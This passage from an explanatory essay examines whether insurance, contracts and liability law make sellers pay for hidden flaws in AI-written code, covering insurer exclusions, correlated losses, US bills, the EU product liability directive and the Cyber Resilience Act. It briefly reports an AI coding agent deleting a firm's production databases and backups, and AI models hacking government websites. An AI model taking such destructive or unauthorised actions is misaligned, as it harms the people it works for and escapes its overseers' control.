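AI-written code is arriving when *f* is higher than it was for older software, at least for programs that people choose to inspect. Anthropic's free scans go to open-source projects, and bounty hunters go where there is money or prestige. An AI-built app with 200 users attracts neither, and its maker may not know that such an inspection is possible. Attackers also had little reason to spend a day on an app that small, but if AI cuts the work to a few minutes, they may be the first to inspect it.

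## Do insurers price the risk of AI-written code?

An app with 200 users may never attract a bug bounty hunter, but if its maker buys insurance, the insurer has a financial reason to ask how carefully the maker works. A fire insurer can visit a factory, charge less if it has sprinklers, and adjust its prices as claims arrive. If insurers could do the same for software, careful sellers would pay less for insurance even when buyers can't judge their code.

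### What a premium can do

Suppose again that attackers break into 5% of sound programs and 40% of flawed ones, and that each break-in costs the seller 200. If an insurer can tell the programs apart and sets premiums just high enough to cover its claims, it charges 10 for a sound program and 80 for a flawed one. Checking costs 50, which is less than the 70 difference in premiums, so the seller checks.

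If the insurer can't tell which programs are sound and half of them are, it charges everyone 45. Insurance then makes matters worse, because a seller can save 50 by skipping the checks without raising its premium, while an uninsured seller would bear the extra losses itself. Careful sellers also pay 45 for protection worth 10, so some will stop buying it. Eling, Jia and Wang, in *Insights*, list the related tendency of riskier firms to seek cover among the obstacles to insuring generative AI.

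An insurer can preserve some of the seller's incentive to run checks by leaving the seller with part of each loss. If the seller pays the first 150, skipping the checks costs it an extra 52.50 on average, which is just enough to make checking worthwhile. But the policy then covers only a quarter of the loss.

A moderately good inspection makes insurance only slightly more expensive for careless sellers than for careful ones. Suppose it passes 90% of sound programs and half of the flawed ones. The insurer would charge 35 for a program that passes and about 68 for one that fails. Since half of the flawed programs pass, a careless seller would pay on average only 13 more than a careful one.

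To price the risk of AI-written code, insurers need to see differences between clients that closely track risk. They also need records of past losses, and losses that don't all happen at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the last two among six conditions for an insurable risk. Even with all three, an insurer prices only the losses its client would bear. If the law doesn't hold a software seller liable for harm to others, the seller's liability premium won't reflect that harm.

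### Which policy would pay

Suppose a clinic's booking system contains AI-written code with a hidden flaw. Three common types of business insurance could be involved.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | The policyholder's costs after an attack or data breach, and often claims over leaked data | The clinic hires investigators and notifies patients |
| Technology errors and omissions (E&O) | Claims that a technology firm's product or service cost a customer money | The clinic sues the developer for its losses |
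| General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation | A flaw in a heating controller starts a fire |

Cyber and E&O policies matter most for security holes, which usually lead to stolen data or lost money. The boundaries between policies are unclear. In *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, the insurer Chubb tells brokers to ask which policy applies when AI output causes a customer loss, but does not answer the question. It also warns that claims for AI losses will not be labelled as such. According to Risk & Insurance's *AI Liability Is No Longer a Future Problem for Risk Managers*, financial losses lead to disputes over whether the model's developer, the firm that built the system or the user was responsible.

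A cyber policy that requires unauthorised access might not pay for damage that occurs without an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* describes such a loss from April 2026, when an AI coding agent deleted PocketOS Software's production databases and their backups in nine seconds. A hidden programming error that corrupted a clinic's records would raise the same problem.

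### Insurers that cover, exclude or stay silent

Romanosky and Robinson of RAND examined insurers' positions on AI losses in *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026. According to Hinton (2026), in *RAND Read The Filings*, the two researchers read policy documents that American insurers had filed with state regulators, along with AI incident databases, federal lawsuits and state laws. Some insurers exclude AI losses, some expressly cover them, and the largest group does neither. RAND identified this last group by elimination, and one company can exclude AI losses in one type of policy while neither excluding nor expressly covering them in another.

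Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard AI exclusions to general liability policies, using forms drafted by the organisation ISO. One exclusion removes cover for injury and damage "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines to include systems that create code (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). Another applies to injury and damage from a firm's products and completed work (Insurance Journal, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, 2026). The maker of the heating controller could lose its cover for the fire if AI wrote the faulty code. The exclusions matter much less for the clinic's stolen records, which general liability policies would seldom cover anyway.

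An exclusion from the insurer W. R. Berkley is more relevant to software firms because Leung and colleagues list it as applying to E&O policies. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* reports that it bars claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI played only a minor part in a product. Some insurers of architects and engineers have also excluded AI-generated specifications, drawings and code.

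Insurers that expressly cover AI mostly cover failures of AI systems. Munich Re covers models that perform badly or invent facts, and AXA XL covers firms against the poisoning of their training data. A booking system written by AI is not necessarily an AI system, because it may contain no model. If it contains none, a policy against a chatbot's false answers would be of little use to the clinic.

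Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats, including insecure AI-generated code, with 26 insurance products and exclusions, using material that was public in May 2026. They classified products from Armilla, AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company), Coalition and Vouch as covering insecure AI-generated code. The position of a fifth seller, Testudo, was unclear.

These classifications rely largely on marketing material rather than signed contracts, and a general phrase such as "AI model error" could count as cover. Leung and colleagues therefore treat their count of covered threats as an upper limit. According to Hinton's account of the RAND report, Coalition's cover is narrower than insurance against faulty AI output, because it applies to security failures and fraudulent payment instructions. It might still pay for a break-in through a hole in AI-written code.

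In Leung and colleagues' sample, insurers had taken some position on 461 combinations of threat and product. Of these, 53% were covered, 28% were unclear and 20% were excluded. These figures are consistent with RAND's finding that most insurers are silent, because the sample deliberately included 14 specialist AI products and doesn't represent the policies that most firms hold.

A policy that doesn't mention AI might pay a client's claim, but it also makes a dispute more likely. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried. They argue that such policies already cover AI liability, and they expect explicit AI cover to grow as cyber insurance did, which became a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

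Insurers may pay victims' claims, but that doesn't mean they charge careless firms more. An insurer that never asked how a client produced its code could cover every resulting loss without giving the client any reason to review the code. AIUC estimates that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in conventional policies and largely unpriced, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. AIUC sells specialist AI coverage, so it has an interest in a high figure.

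### Does anyone ask how the code was written?

There is little public evidence that insurers ask about AI-written code, and even less that they price it separately. CloudApper's *Why your cyber insurance policy may not cover a breach* claims that insurers have started asking at renewal how clients built, secured and maintained their applications. CloudApper sells AI software to businesses, so this is weak evidence without an insurer's own form to support it. Sellers's *Your client’s staff are pasting data into ChatGPT* reports that a panel of British specialists described a market with no standard question even about clients' general use of AI. Insurance Thought Leadership's *AI Security Risks Challenge Cyber Insurers* says that the usual questionnaires don't capture the many components that firms now use to build AI applications.

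It matters which question insurers choose. In the earlier example, 90% of reviewed programs and 10% of unreviewed ones were sound, and sellers reviewed 90% of human-written programs and 80% of AI-written ones. With the break-in rates above, the fair premiums would be:

| What the insurer knows | Lower premium | Higher premium | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI wrote the program | 22.60 (human) | 28.20 (AI) | 5.60 |
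| Whether anyone reviewed it | 17 (reviewed) | 73 (unreviewed) | 56 |

A surcharge for AI would be too small to change how sellers work, whereas a discount for review would repay the 50 that the review costs. But a client can easily tick a box saying it reviews its code, and checking the answer is expensive. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that judging cyber risk can require deep technical expertise and intrusive access to a firm's systems. An insurer won't pay for that if the annual premium is a few hundred dollars, as it probably is for the small app makers that most need inspection.

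Of the products Leung and colleagues list, AIUC's comes closest to combining insurance with inspection, because it is tied to an audit against the company's own standard. But that standard is for AI agents, so passing the audit would not show that ordinary AI-written software was safe.

Insurers could learn from claims instead. If 1.5% of firms with human-written code and 2% of firms with AI-written code filed a claim each year, an insurer would need a year of data on about 11,000 firms of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, many of the firms would be using newer models. The insurer would also have to record whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty line in each case, which investigators often can't establish.

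No seller in Leung and colleagues' list of insurance that expressly covers AI has published its claims record, and Armilla and AIUC had sold such cover for less than two years. Public records are a poor substitute because they mostly concern other harms. Of the 713 generative AI incidents that RAND examined, 599 concerned misinformation or deepfakes, and 150 of 249 lawsuits were about intellectual property or how developers trained their models. Sellers (2026) points out in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* that firms that merely use AI barely appear in these data. That could mean that their losses are rare, but someone recording a break-in through a flaw in AI-written code would probably list it as an ordinary hack.

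### When many clients have the same flaw

Insurance works best when only a few clients have losses in the same year. If 1,000 insured firms each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through a hidden flaw, claims average $10 million a year whether or not the firms share the same flaws. But claims in a bad year are much higher if the flaws are shared.

| How firms share flaws | Chance that claims exceed $20 million in a year | Claims in such a year |
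|---|---|---|
| Each firm has its own | Under 0.2% | Usually $21–23 million |
| Ten AI models, each giving 100 firms the same flaw | 9.6% | $100 million or more |
| One model giving all 1,000 firms the same flaw | 1% | $1 billion |

(The table assumes that when attackers discover a shared flaw, they hit every firm that has it.)

If flaws occurred independently across the 1,000 insured firms, an insurer with $20 million available could almost always pay its claims, but if all the firms shared one flaw, it would need $1 billion. Premiums for expected claims, at $10,000 per firm, would supply $10 million of that. Holding the other $990 million in reserve at a cost of 8% a year would add about $79,000 to each firm's premium, and few firms would pay it. The added charge would also depend more on which model a firm uses than on how carefully it works.

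Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few AI models the only new insurability problem in their study. They cite Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who thinks insurers could absorb a very large loss at one client but could not easily price an AI provider's mistake that hits many clients at once. They found no public product that covers this risk across an insurer's clients. Investors already buy bonds that cover hurricane losses, but there is no agreement on which measurable event should trigger a payout for AI losses.

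Their main example is a model that fails for all its users at once. Flaws copied into code are different, because they stay in finished products after the model's maker has corrected or replaced the model.

Some evidence suggests that models repeat the same mistakes. *AI Code in the Wild* describes near-identical templates, and Claude Opus 4.8 made many of the same mistakes as older models on Improta and colleagues' deliberately hard tasks. These models came from different companies, so an insurer might not reduce the risk much by choosing clients with different AI suppliers. *Switching AI providers does not make clients' risks independent* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a similar warning from researchers at Zurich and the University of St. Gallen.

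Neither finding measures correlated losses, and people also repeat one another's mistakes, for example by copying from the same tutorials. Two firms can have the same type of flaw in different places, so an attacker has to find each one separately. Their losses would then be less correlated than in the table's shared cases, though automated attacks could reduce the difference, as the 2008 wave of SQL injection showed.

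Insurers have faced shared flaws before, since many clients run the same operating system or programming language. When the PHP flaws became public, a firm could check which version it had and install the update. A mistake that a model has copied into thousands of programs has no version number, and each firm must find and repair its own copy. An insurer therefore can't easily tell how many clients are exposed.

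### Is an exclusion a price?

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers are "regulating by withdrawal" when they refuse to cover AI losses, and that an uninsurable activity is effectively prohibited for many American businesses. On this view, exclusions act like an extremely high premium and signal to firms that the risk is serious.

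An exclusion can encourage more care than a badly set premium. In the worked example, an excluded seller bears the whole loss of 200, so skipping the checks again costs it 70 on average. This works only if the seller has enough money to pay for the harm and knows that it has no cover. A vibe coder with $2,000 in the bank, for example, would not bear most of a $200,000 loss.

But a broad exclusion doesn't distinguish between careful and careless firms. Under Berkley's wording, a firm whose engineers review every AI-written line loses the same cover as one that reviews nothing. A firm can regain cover by giving up AI, or perhaps by concealing its use, but not by reviewing its code more thoroughly. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could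 Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

RAND's finding that most insurers are silent is a bigger problem for the argument, because their clients have received no such signal. RAND also had no data on how many insurers have adopted the ISO exclusions, though ISO's standard forms appear in more than 80% of American property and casualty policies. A specialist quoted in Insurance Journal expects insurers to start using the exclusions soon, but says it may take some time to learn how widely they do.

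Insurance Insider's *Is the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?* (2026) reports that falling prices for liability insurance are making insurers reluctant to exclude AI, presumably because clients could switch to a competitor.

Cyber insurance prices show no warning sign either. They fell in the United States for eight straight quarters to early 2026, according to figures from the rating agency AM Best in Virima's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Cyber Insurance*. Meanwhile, claims rose to 53% of premiums in 2025, the second annual increase in a row. Insurers still took in far more than they paid in claims, so the fall in prices may have been reasonable. But average prices fell while AI wrote a growing share of clients' software, so any surcharge for AI-written code was too small or too rare to reverse the trend.

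## Who pays when hidden flaws cause harm: contracts and liability law

An insurer that covers a seller's liability pays only what the seller owes to others. In most software sales the seller owes very little, because its contract disclaims responsibility and courts usually enforce it. This will partly change in the European Union from 9 December 2026, when people harmed by defective software will be able to claim some kinds of compensation from its maker without proving that the maker was careless.

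### How much of the harm a seller must bear

Suppose a hidden flaw could cause $2 million of harm, and a $20,000 review would cut the chance of that from 4% to 1%. The review would lower the expected harm from $80,000 to $20,000, saving $60,000, well above its price. Whether the seller pays for it depends on how much of that saving the seller receives.

| Seller's position | What the review saves the seller | Does the seller pay for it? |
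|---|---|---|
| Bears all the harm | $60,000 | Yes |
| Bears 10% of the harm | $6,000 | No |
| Owes all of it but has only $300,000 | $9,000 | No |
| Owes all of it, but victims win only one case in four | $15,000 | No |

The review pays for itself only if the seller bears at least a third of the harm. Even a seller liable for all the harm needs about $667,000 in assets for the review to be worthwhile, because it can't pay out more than it has. Stricter law gives a seller with less no added reason to pay for the review, and many makers of AI-built apps probably have less. Compulsory insurance could help if careless firms paid higher premiums, but insurers seldom seem to ask how their clients produce code.

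If AI cut the cost of an equally good review to $5,000, all four sellers in the table would pay for it. A fairly weak liability rule might then be enough to make most sellers careful.

### Contracts that leave the loss with the buyer

A commercial software licence typically excludes most warranties and caps damages, often at what the customer paid over the previous year. If a clinic pays $3,000 a year for a booking system and loses $200,000 because of a flaw in it, such a cap leaves the clinic with $197,000 of the loss. Open-source licences usually provide the software "as is", with no warranty.

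Vendors of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code the tools generate, as Klotz noted, so a developer who sells that code can't normally recover anything from the vendor. The developer's own licence then passes most of the risk to the clinic, whose patients have records in the system but signed neither contract.

A Washington State case shows how much these clauses can protect a seller. In 1993 the construction company M. A. Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid about $1.95 million too low. Mortenson's staff had seen repeated error messages and submitted the bid anyway. But Timberline already knew of the bug and had sent a newer version to some customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court enforced the licence, which limited Mortenson's remedy to the fee it had paid.

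A large customer such as a bank can sometimes negotiate a higher cap on the seller's liability or refuse to sign, but a clinic normally has to accept the standard terms. Courts also refuse to enforce some disclaimers, for example where the seller committed fraud, but an ordinary programming error is not fraud.

The economic argument for letting buyers carry the risk is that they may pay a lower price in return and are often best placed to limit the damage, for instance by keeping backups. But buyers can only demand a fair discount for a risk they can judge. In the credence-good model, liability was one of the two conditions that could keep an expert honest, and a disclaimer removes that liability.

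### Lost money in American courts

A victim without a useful contract might sue in tort, which covers wrongful harm even between people with no contract. American courts limit such claims through the economic loss rule, under which someone who has lost only money, with no injury or damage to other property, generally cannot recover it.

In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim by companies that had chartered ships with faulty turbines, partly because commercial parties can use warranties to settle who bears such losses. Judges also worry about claims without limit, since an outage at one payment company could cost thousands of shops a day's sales.

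The first reason applies poorly to software. The clinic could in principle have bargained for a warranty, but it had no way to tell how much it needed one. Its patients could not have bargained at all. Courts have disagreed over whether the rule blocks claims after data breaches. Victims usually sue the organisation that held their data, which may not have known that the software was flawed.

If a software flaw causes physical harm, such as a house fire started by a heating controller, the homeowner can sue in tort, although American courts have long disagreed about whether software by itself is a "product" subject to strict liability. But the typical security hole causes leaked records, stolen money and lost business, which are the losses tort law handles worst.

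### American proposals in late 2026

In its March 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden administration promised to work with Congress on a law "establishing liability for software products and services" (Friedman, 2023, *Industry awaits details on software liability legislation under Biden national cyber strategy*), but Congress did not pass one. *The MAGA Case for Software Liability* (Dempsey, 2025) argues that software liability would serve the new administration's own aims in security, efficient government and innovation, although one would normally assume the idea was dead after the change of president.

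President Trump's March 2026 strategy contains much less about liability. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) contrasts the strategy's brief list of priorities with the 2023 plan to shift liability for insecure software to the companies that provide it. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, quotes the strategy's promise to "address liability", but the promise appears in a passage about reducing compliance burdens, so it could easily mean protecting companies from lawsuits.

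Congress took up AI liability again in autumn 2026, after AI companies disclosed that their models had hacked government websites and other firms. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Hawley's plan targets reckless design by developers and reckless deployment by users. Most other Republicans on his subcommittee stressed competition with China instead.

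The bill would not cover ordinary hidden flaws in AI-written code. If an AI agent broke into the clinic's booking system, the agent's developer or operator might have to pay under it, but the company that sold the clinic the vulnerable system would not.

Paul Ohm, a law professor who testified at Hawley's hearing, thinks existing law can help, including state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's power to act against unfair and deceptive trade practices. He also urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness. His suggestion, like Hawley's, concerns the companies that build AI systems.

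Other proposals would change liability in opposite directions. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI systems to sue the developers. A Senate bill on telecommunications security would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to act against them, according to EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*. EPIC, a privacy group, opposes the bill, so its description is unlikely to be generous. As of early December 2026, the United States has no general federal law that makes software makers pay for hidden flaws.

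### Software as a product in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a 1985 law on defective products. Both impose strict liability, a duty to compensate for harm from a defective product even if no one proves negligence. The new directive settles an old dispute by listing software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet.

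Under the EU directive, anyone who develops a program, has somebody else develop it, or sells it under their own name counts as its manufacturer. A vibe coder who sells an app therefore has the same duty as a large company, even if they never read the code. It is less clear whether the AI tool's vendor is liable. The tool is itself software, but under the directive's preamble, bare source code counts as information, which product liability does not cover. The developer who turns generated code into a finished app will probably face most claims alone.

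A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A security vulnerability can make it defective. A maker can't reduce what it owes by blaming the attacker, but a victim who carelessly failed to install a security update may receive less.

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the cause was an update under its control, or the lack of an update needed for safety. The directive makes the manufacturer liable for harm caused by a missing update that it could have supplied, but does not require anyone to issue updates. Releasing a better version does not by itself prove that the old one was defective, so sellers have less reason to delay repairs for fear of lawsuits.

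**Undiscoverable flaws.** A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. Cheap AI inspection could make this defence very narrow for software. If a widely available tool would have found the pasted table name in a database command, the manufacturer can hardly argue that the flaw was undiscoverable. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a flaw that no tool could find in 2027 might count as discoverable in 2029. Member states may keep existing rules that deny manufacturers this defence.

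**Evidence.** The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, which would be nearly impossible for an ordinary user without the source code. The directive makes this easier in stages:

1. If the claimant presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets.
2. If the manufacturer fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product is defective.
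3. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctions in normal use.
4. If the evidence is still too technical for the claimant to prove the case, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut each presumption. For AI-written code, the most useful evidence would probably be records of who reviewed which change. A firm that reviewed nothing has no such records to hand over, but it will also struggle to rebut a presumption against it.

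No licence term can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person, and no national law can cap it. Victims have three years to sue from the time they learn, or should have learned, of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. The right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to appear. GitHub estimates that a typical vulnerability takes four years to come to light, which is well within the ten-year limit. A flaw that stayed hidden for as long as the PHP ones would surface after that limit, unless a substantial modification had restarted the ten-year period.

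**Open source.** The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If a company builds a volunteer's library into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for defects in the library. The directive would normally cover the library if the volunteer charged for it or collected users' personal data for purposes beyond improving its security, compatibility or interoperability.

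### A hacked app and a clinic that loses revenue

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, though an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim and an organisation can sue on victims' behalf. The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the destruction of private data. These limits matter for software because a company harmed by a defect cannot use the directive to claim for its own losses.

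Suppose a woman in Munich keeps photos, messages and some work files in an app that its maker built with AI and began selling in January 2027. An attacker exploits a security hole in the app to read, publish and delete her files, and uses her saved bank details to take €3,000.

| Her loss | Can she claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Deleted family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost |
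| Deleted work files | No, because she used them professionally |
| Published messages | No, a leak does not count as destruction of data |
| A medically recognised psychological illness that results | Probably, as a personal injury |
| The stolen €3,000 | No, if it is a purely financial loss |

The directive would cover a laptop that she used for both work and private life if faulty software ruined it, but it excludes even a file that she used for both. She may have a separate claim over the leak under data-protection law, which the directive does not change. That law regulates organisations that process personal data, which probably include the app's maker but might not include a company that merely sold a program for others to run.

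A court may also put a low value on family photos, and few people would sue over €100. An organisation that brought one case for 18,000 users who each lost €100 would be claiming €1.8 million, a large sum for a small maker. However, the best-known failures of AI-built apps, including those connected with Lovable and those found by Red Access, mainly exposed people's data without destroying it, and the directive would not have covered the exposure itself.

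If a flaw puts a clinic's booking system out of action for a week, the clinic might lose €40,000 in revenue. A clinic that is a company can't claim under the directive. A dentist who owns the practice personally is a natural person, but the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or professional data. Both would have to rely on the contract, which caps the supplier's liability. If the flaw also corrupted a patient's record and the patient received the wrong drug as a result, the patient could claim compensation from the software's maker without having a contract with it.

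The directive therefore raises the seller's share of some harms to 100% and leaves its share of others unchanged. If injuries and destroyed private data made up a tenth of the $2 million harm in the opening example, and lost revenue and leaked records made up the rest, the seller would still bear only 10% of the total and would still skip the $20,000 review.

The rule on lost money also applies to AI agents. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries but not for financial losses. In October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an agent their login details.

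### National laws that may come late

An EU directive requires member states to pass national laws, which courts generally apply in disputes between private parties. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass theirs. Germany's parliament did so on 8 October, and the law was officially published on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria's justice ministry submitted a draft in late October, but by 4 December the government had not sent parliament a bill.

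Januschewsky is a communications consultant who builds his own tools with Claude Code and is about to release an app to outside testers, so the rules will soon apply to him. He advises other small Austrian makers to act as if the new law were already in force, because the directive leaves Austria little room to change the rules. An Austrian victim could be worse off if parliament misses the deadline, because courts would probably have to work from the 1988 law, under which it was uncertain whether software was a product.

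### The duty to report attacks

The Cyber Resilience Act, a separate European Union law, regulates the security of products with digital elements, which include both devices and software. As a regulation it applies directly, without national laws to implement it. Its first major obligation took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must report this to a national computer-security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* guidance sets out the timetable:

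| Deadline | What the manufacturer must send |
|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the attacks | An early warning |
| 72 hours after learning of them | General information on the flaw, the attack and any protective measures |
| 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available | A final report |

For severe security incidents, the first two steps are the same, and the final report is due a month after the second. The manufacturer must also inform affected users and tell them how to protect themselves. If it does not do this in time, the national team may tell them instead.

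The duty covers products already on the market and, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, even those the manufacturer no longer supports. Manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws. The duty starts when they learn of an attack, whether from their own monitoring, a customer's complaint or a news report.

The main security duties follow on 11 December 2027, according to the software-industry group SAFECode. Manufacturers will have to assess each product's security risks, check third-party components, and repair vulnerabilities throughout a support period. That period must be at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. Buyers must be able to see the end date before they pay, so they can compare products on this aspect of security. Regulators will be able to fine a company that breaks the main duties up to €15 million or 2.5% of its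 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The checks on components matter especially for AI coding tools, which often choose and install open-source packages themselves. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in such a package will have to report it to the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This would give maintainers some of the help they now lack.

The Act provides only a limited signal of quality. Compliant products will carry the CE mark, which also appears on many products other than software, and for most software the manufacturer may assess compliance itself. The Act generally covers online services only if they support a product that the customer has, so an app that runs entirely in a web browser, as many AI-built apps do, may fall outside it even though the liability directive covers the app.

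### Disclosure and liability do different jobs

In the condition *f* × *d* × *L* > *C*, a reporting duty raises *d*, the chance that buyers learn of a flaw once someone has found it. Liability raises *L*, the seller's loss, by making the seller pay for the flaw.

The effect on *d* is small, because manufacturers only have to report flaws that attackers are already using. VulnCheck puts these at about 1.4% of catalogued flaws. Suppose buyers hear of half of all catalogued flaws, including half of those under attack. If they now hear of every flaw under attack, the overall share rises only from 50% to 50.7%. The extra warnings may still prevent a good deal of harm, because they concern the most dangerous flaws, but they add little to a seller's incentive to review a new program.

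Because the duty covers only what a company knows, it could also reward companies for not monitoring their products for attacks, since they would have less to report. To reduce this problem, the Act provides that reporting a flaw does not in itself increase the reporter's liability. But the facts in a report might still help a victim prove a case, so a cautious lawyer may want to keep the report short.

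From December 2027 the two laws should reinforce each other. A victim who shows that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm can ask the court to presume that the product was defective. A company that skipped its security duties would then face claims from injured users as well as a possible fine. No court has yet ruled on how closely a security rule must match the harm.

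### The October 2026 split in the European Parliament

The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025 in a drive to simplify EU law. On 22 October 2026, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen disagreed in Parliament over whether to bring such rules back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members want AI companies to be liable for harm from their models, as other manufacturers are for their products. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes and whose maker has to pay. She wants a new law to cover testing and development too.

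Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the EU already has a full set of rules in the AI Act, its general law on AI systems. That is a weak answer on compensation, because regulating AI companies doesn't by itself compensate their victims. Her argument is stronger when combined with the product directive, which covers AI systems and had not yet begun to apply at the time of the debate.

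The dispute matters less for hidden flaws than news coverage suggests, because a booking system may contain AI-written code but no AI model, and the new directive will treat it like any other program. The directive leaves out some losses, mainly data leaks and lost money, and these would remain uncovered unless a new AI law also applied to ordinary software.

### Would liability do more harm than good?

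Critics of software liability worry most about small makers, because an app that earns $500 a month cannot cover a $20,000 review. But strict liability does not require a review. Suppose a review would cut the chance of harm from 4% to 1%. If the worst harm the app could cause is $50,000, the review reduces the expected harm by only $1,500, so a sensible maker would skip it and accept an expected cost of $2,000. If the app could cause $2 million of harm, the expected cost without a review is $80,000, while the app earns $6,000 a year, so society may be better off without it. The Cyber Resilience Act's fixed duties, such as keeping documentation for ten years, are harder to defend on these grounds because low-risk products must meet them too.

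The EU has also tried to protect small software firms from their larger customers. A company that builds a small firm's program into its own product can agree in the contract not to recover its losses from that firm, though the victim can still sue both. Such an agreement probably helps the small supplier win business, but it weakens the supplier's incentive to be careful unless the larger company checks its work.

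Exempting volunteers from liability answers part of the objection about open source. A company that ships a free library inside its product now has a reason to inspect it or pay someone to maintain it. It could also replace the library with code written by a language model, which might be worse. A maintainer who starts charging for a package takes on liability for it, yet in Koren and colleagues' model, maintainers need that income if AI agents cut them off from their users.

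Politicians also argue that liability slows innovation. Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst both warned at Hawley's hearing against falling behind China. The EU argues in its directive that clear rules on compensation will instead encourage people to adopt new technology. Neither side offered a measurement. A rule that makes sellers pay for harm will stop some products, and the argument is over how many of those would have been worth having.

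Unclear standards are a more serious difficulty. Almost every large program has flaws, so a court can't treat every flaw as proof that the product was unacceptable. A standard such as "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" gives a programmer little guidance on how much checking is enough. Lawyers have worked for decades on how to design a better-defined standard, as the Atlantic Council's *Design questions in the software liability debate* (2024) recounts.

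A common reply is a safe harbour, a rule that protects a seller from liability if it followed specified good practice. The 2023 American strategy included one. A safe harbour can strengthen the incentive to be careful. Suppose a seller with $600,000 faces the original choice. Under strict liability, the review reduces its expected loss by 3% of $600,000, or $18,000, so it skips the review. If the review also brought complete protection from liability, the seller would avoid the whole 4% risk, worth $24,000, and would pay for the review. Victims would then bear the remaining 1% risk.

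The result then depends on what the safe harbour requires. If a $5,000 certificate that does nothing to reduce the risk were enough, even a seller with millions would buy it and skip the review, the chance of harm would stay at 4%, and victims would receive nothing. The near-identical SOC 2 reports described earlier suggest that a market for such certificates could grow quickly. A demanding requirement avoids this but has to be updated as the tools change. A rule written in 2024 might accept a clean scan as proof of good practice, although scanners miss many serious flaws.

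Some American states already have safe harbours, but these protect organisations that suffer a breach, not software makers as such. The law firm Crowell & Moring lists Iowa's, in force since July 2023, and Oklahoma's, in force since January 2026. In Oklahoma, an organisation that holds personal data can defend itself by showing that it used "reasonable safeguards" and gave proper notice of the breach. A court would still have to decide what counts as reasonable.
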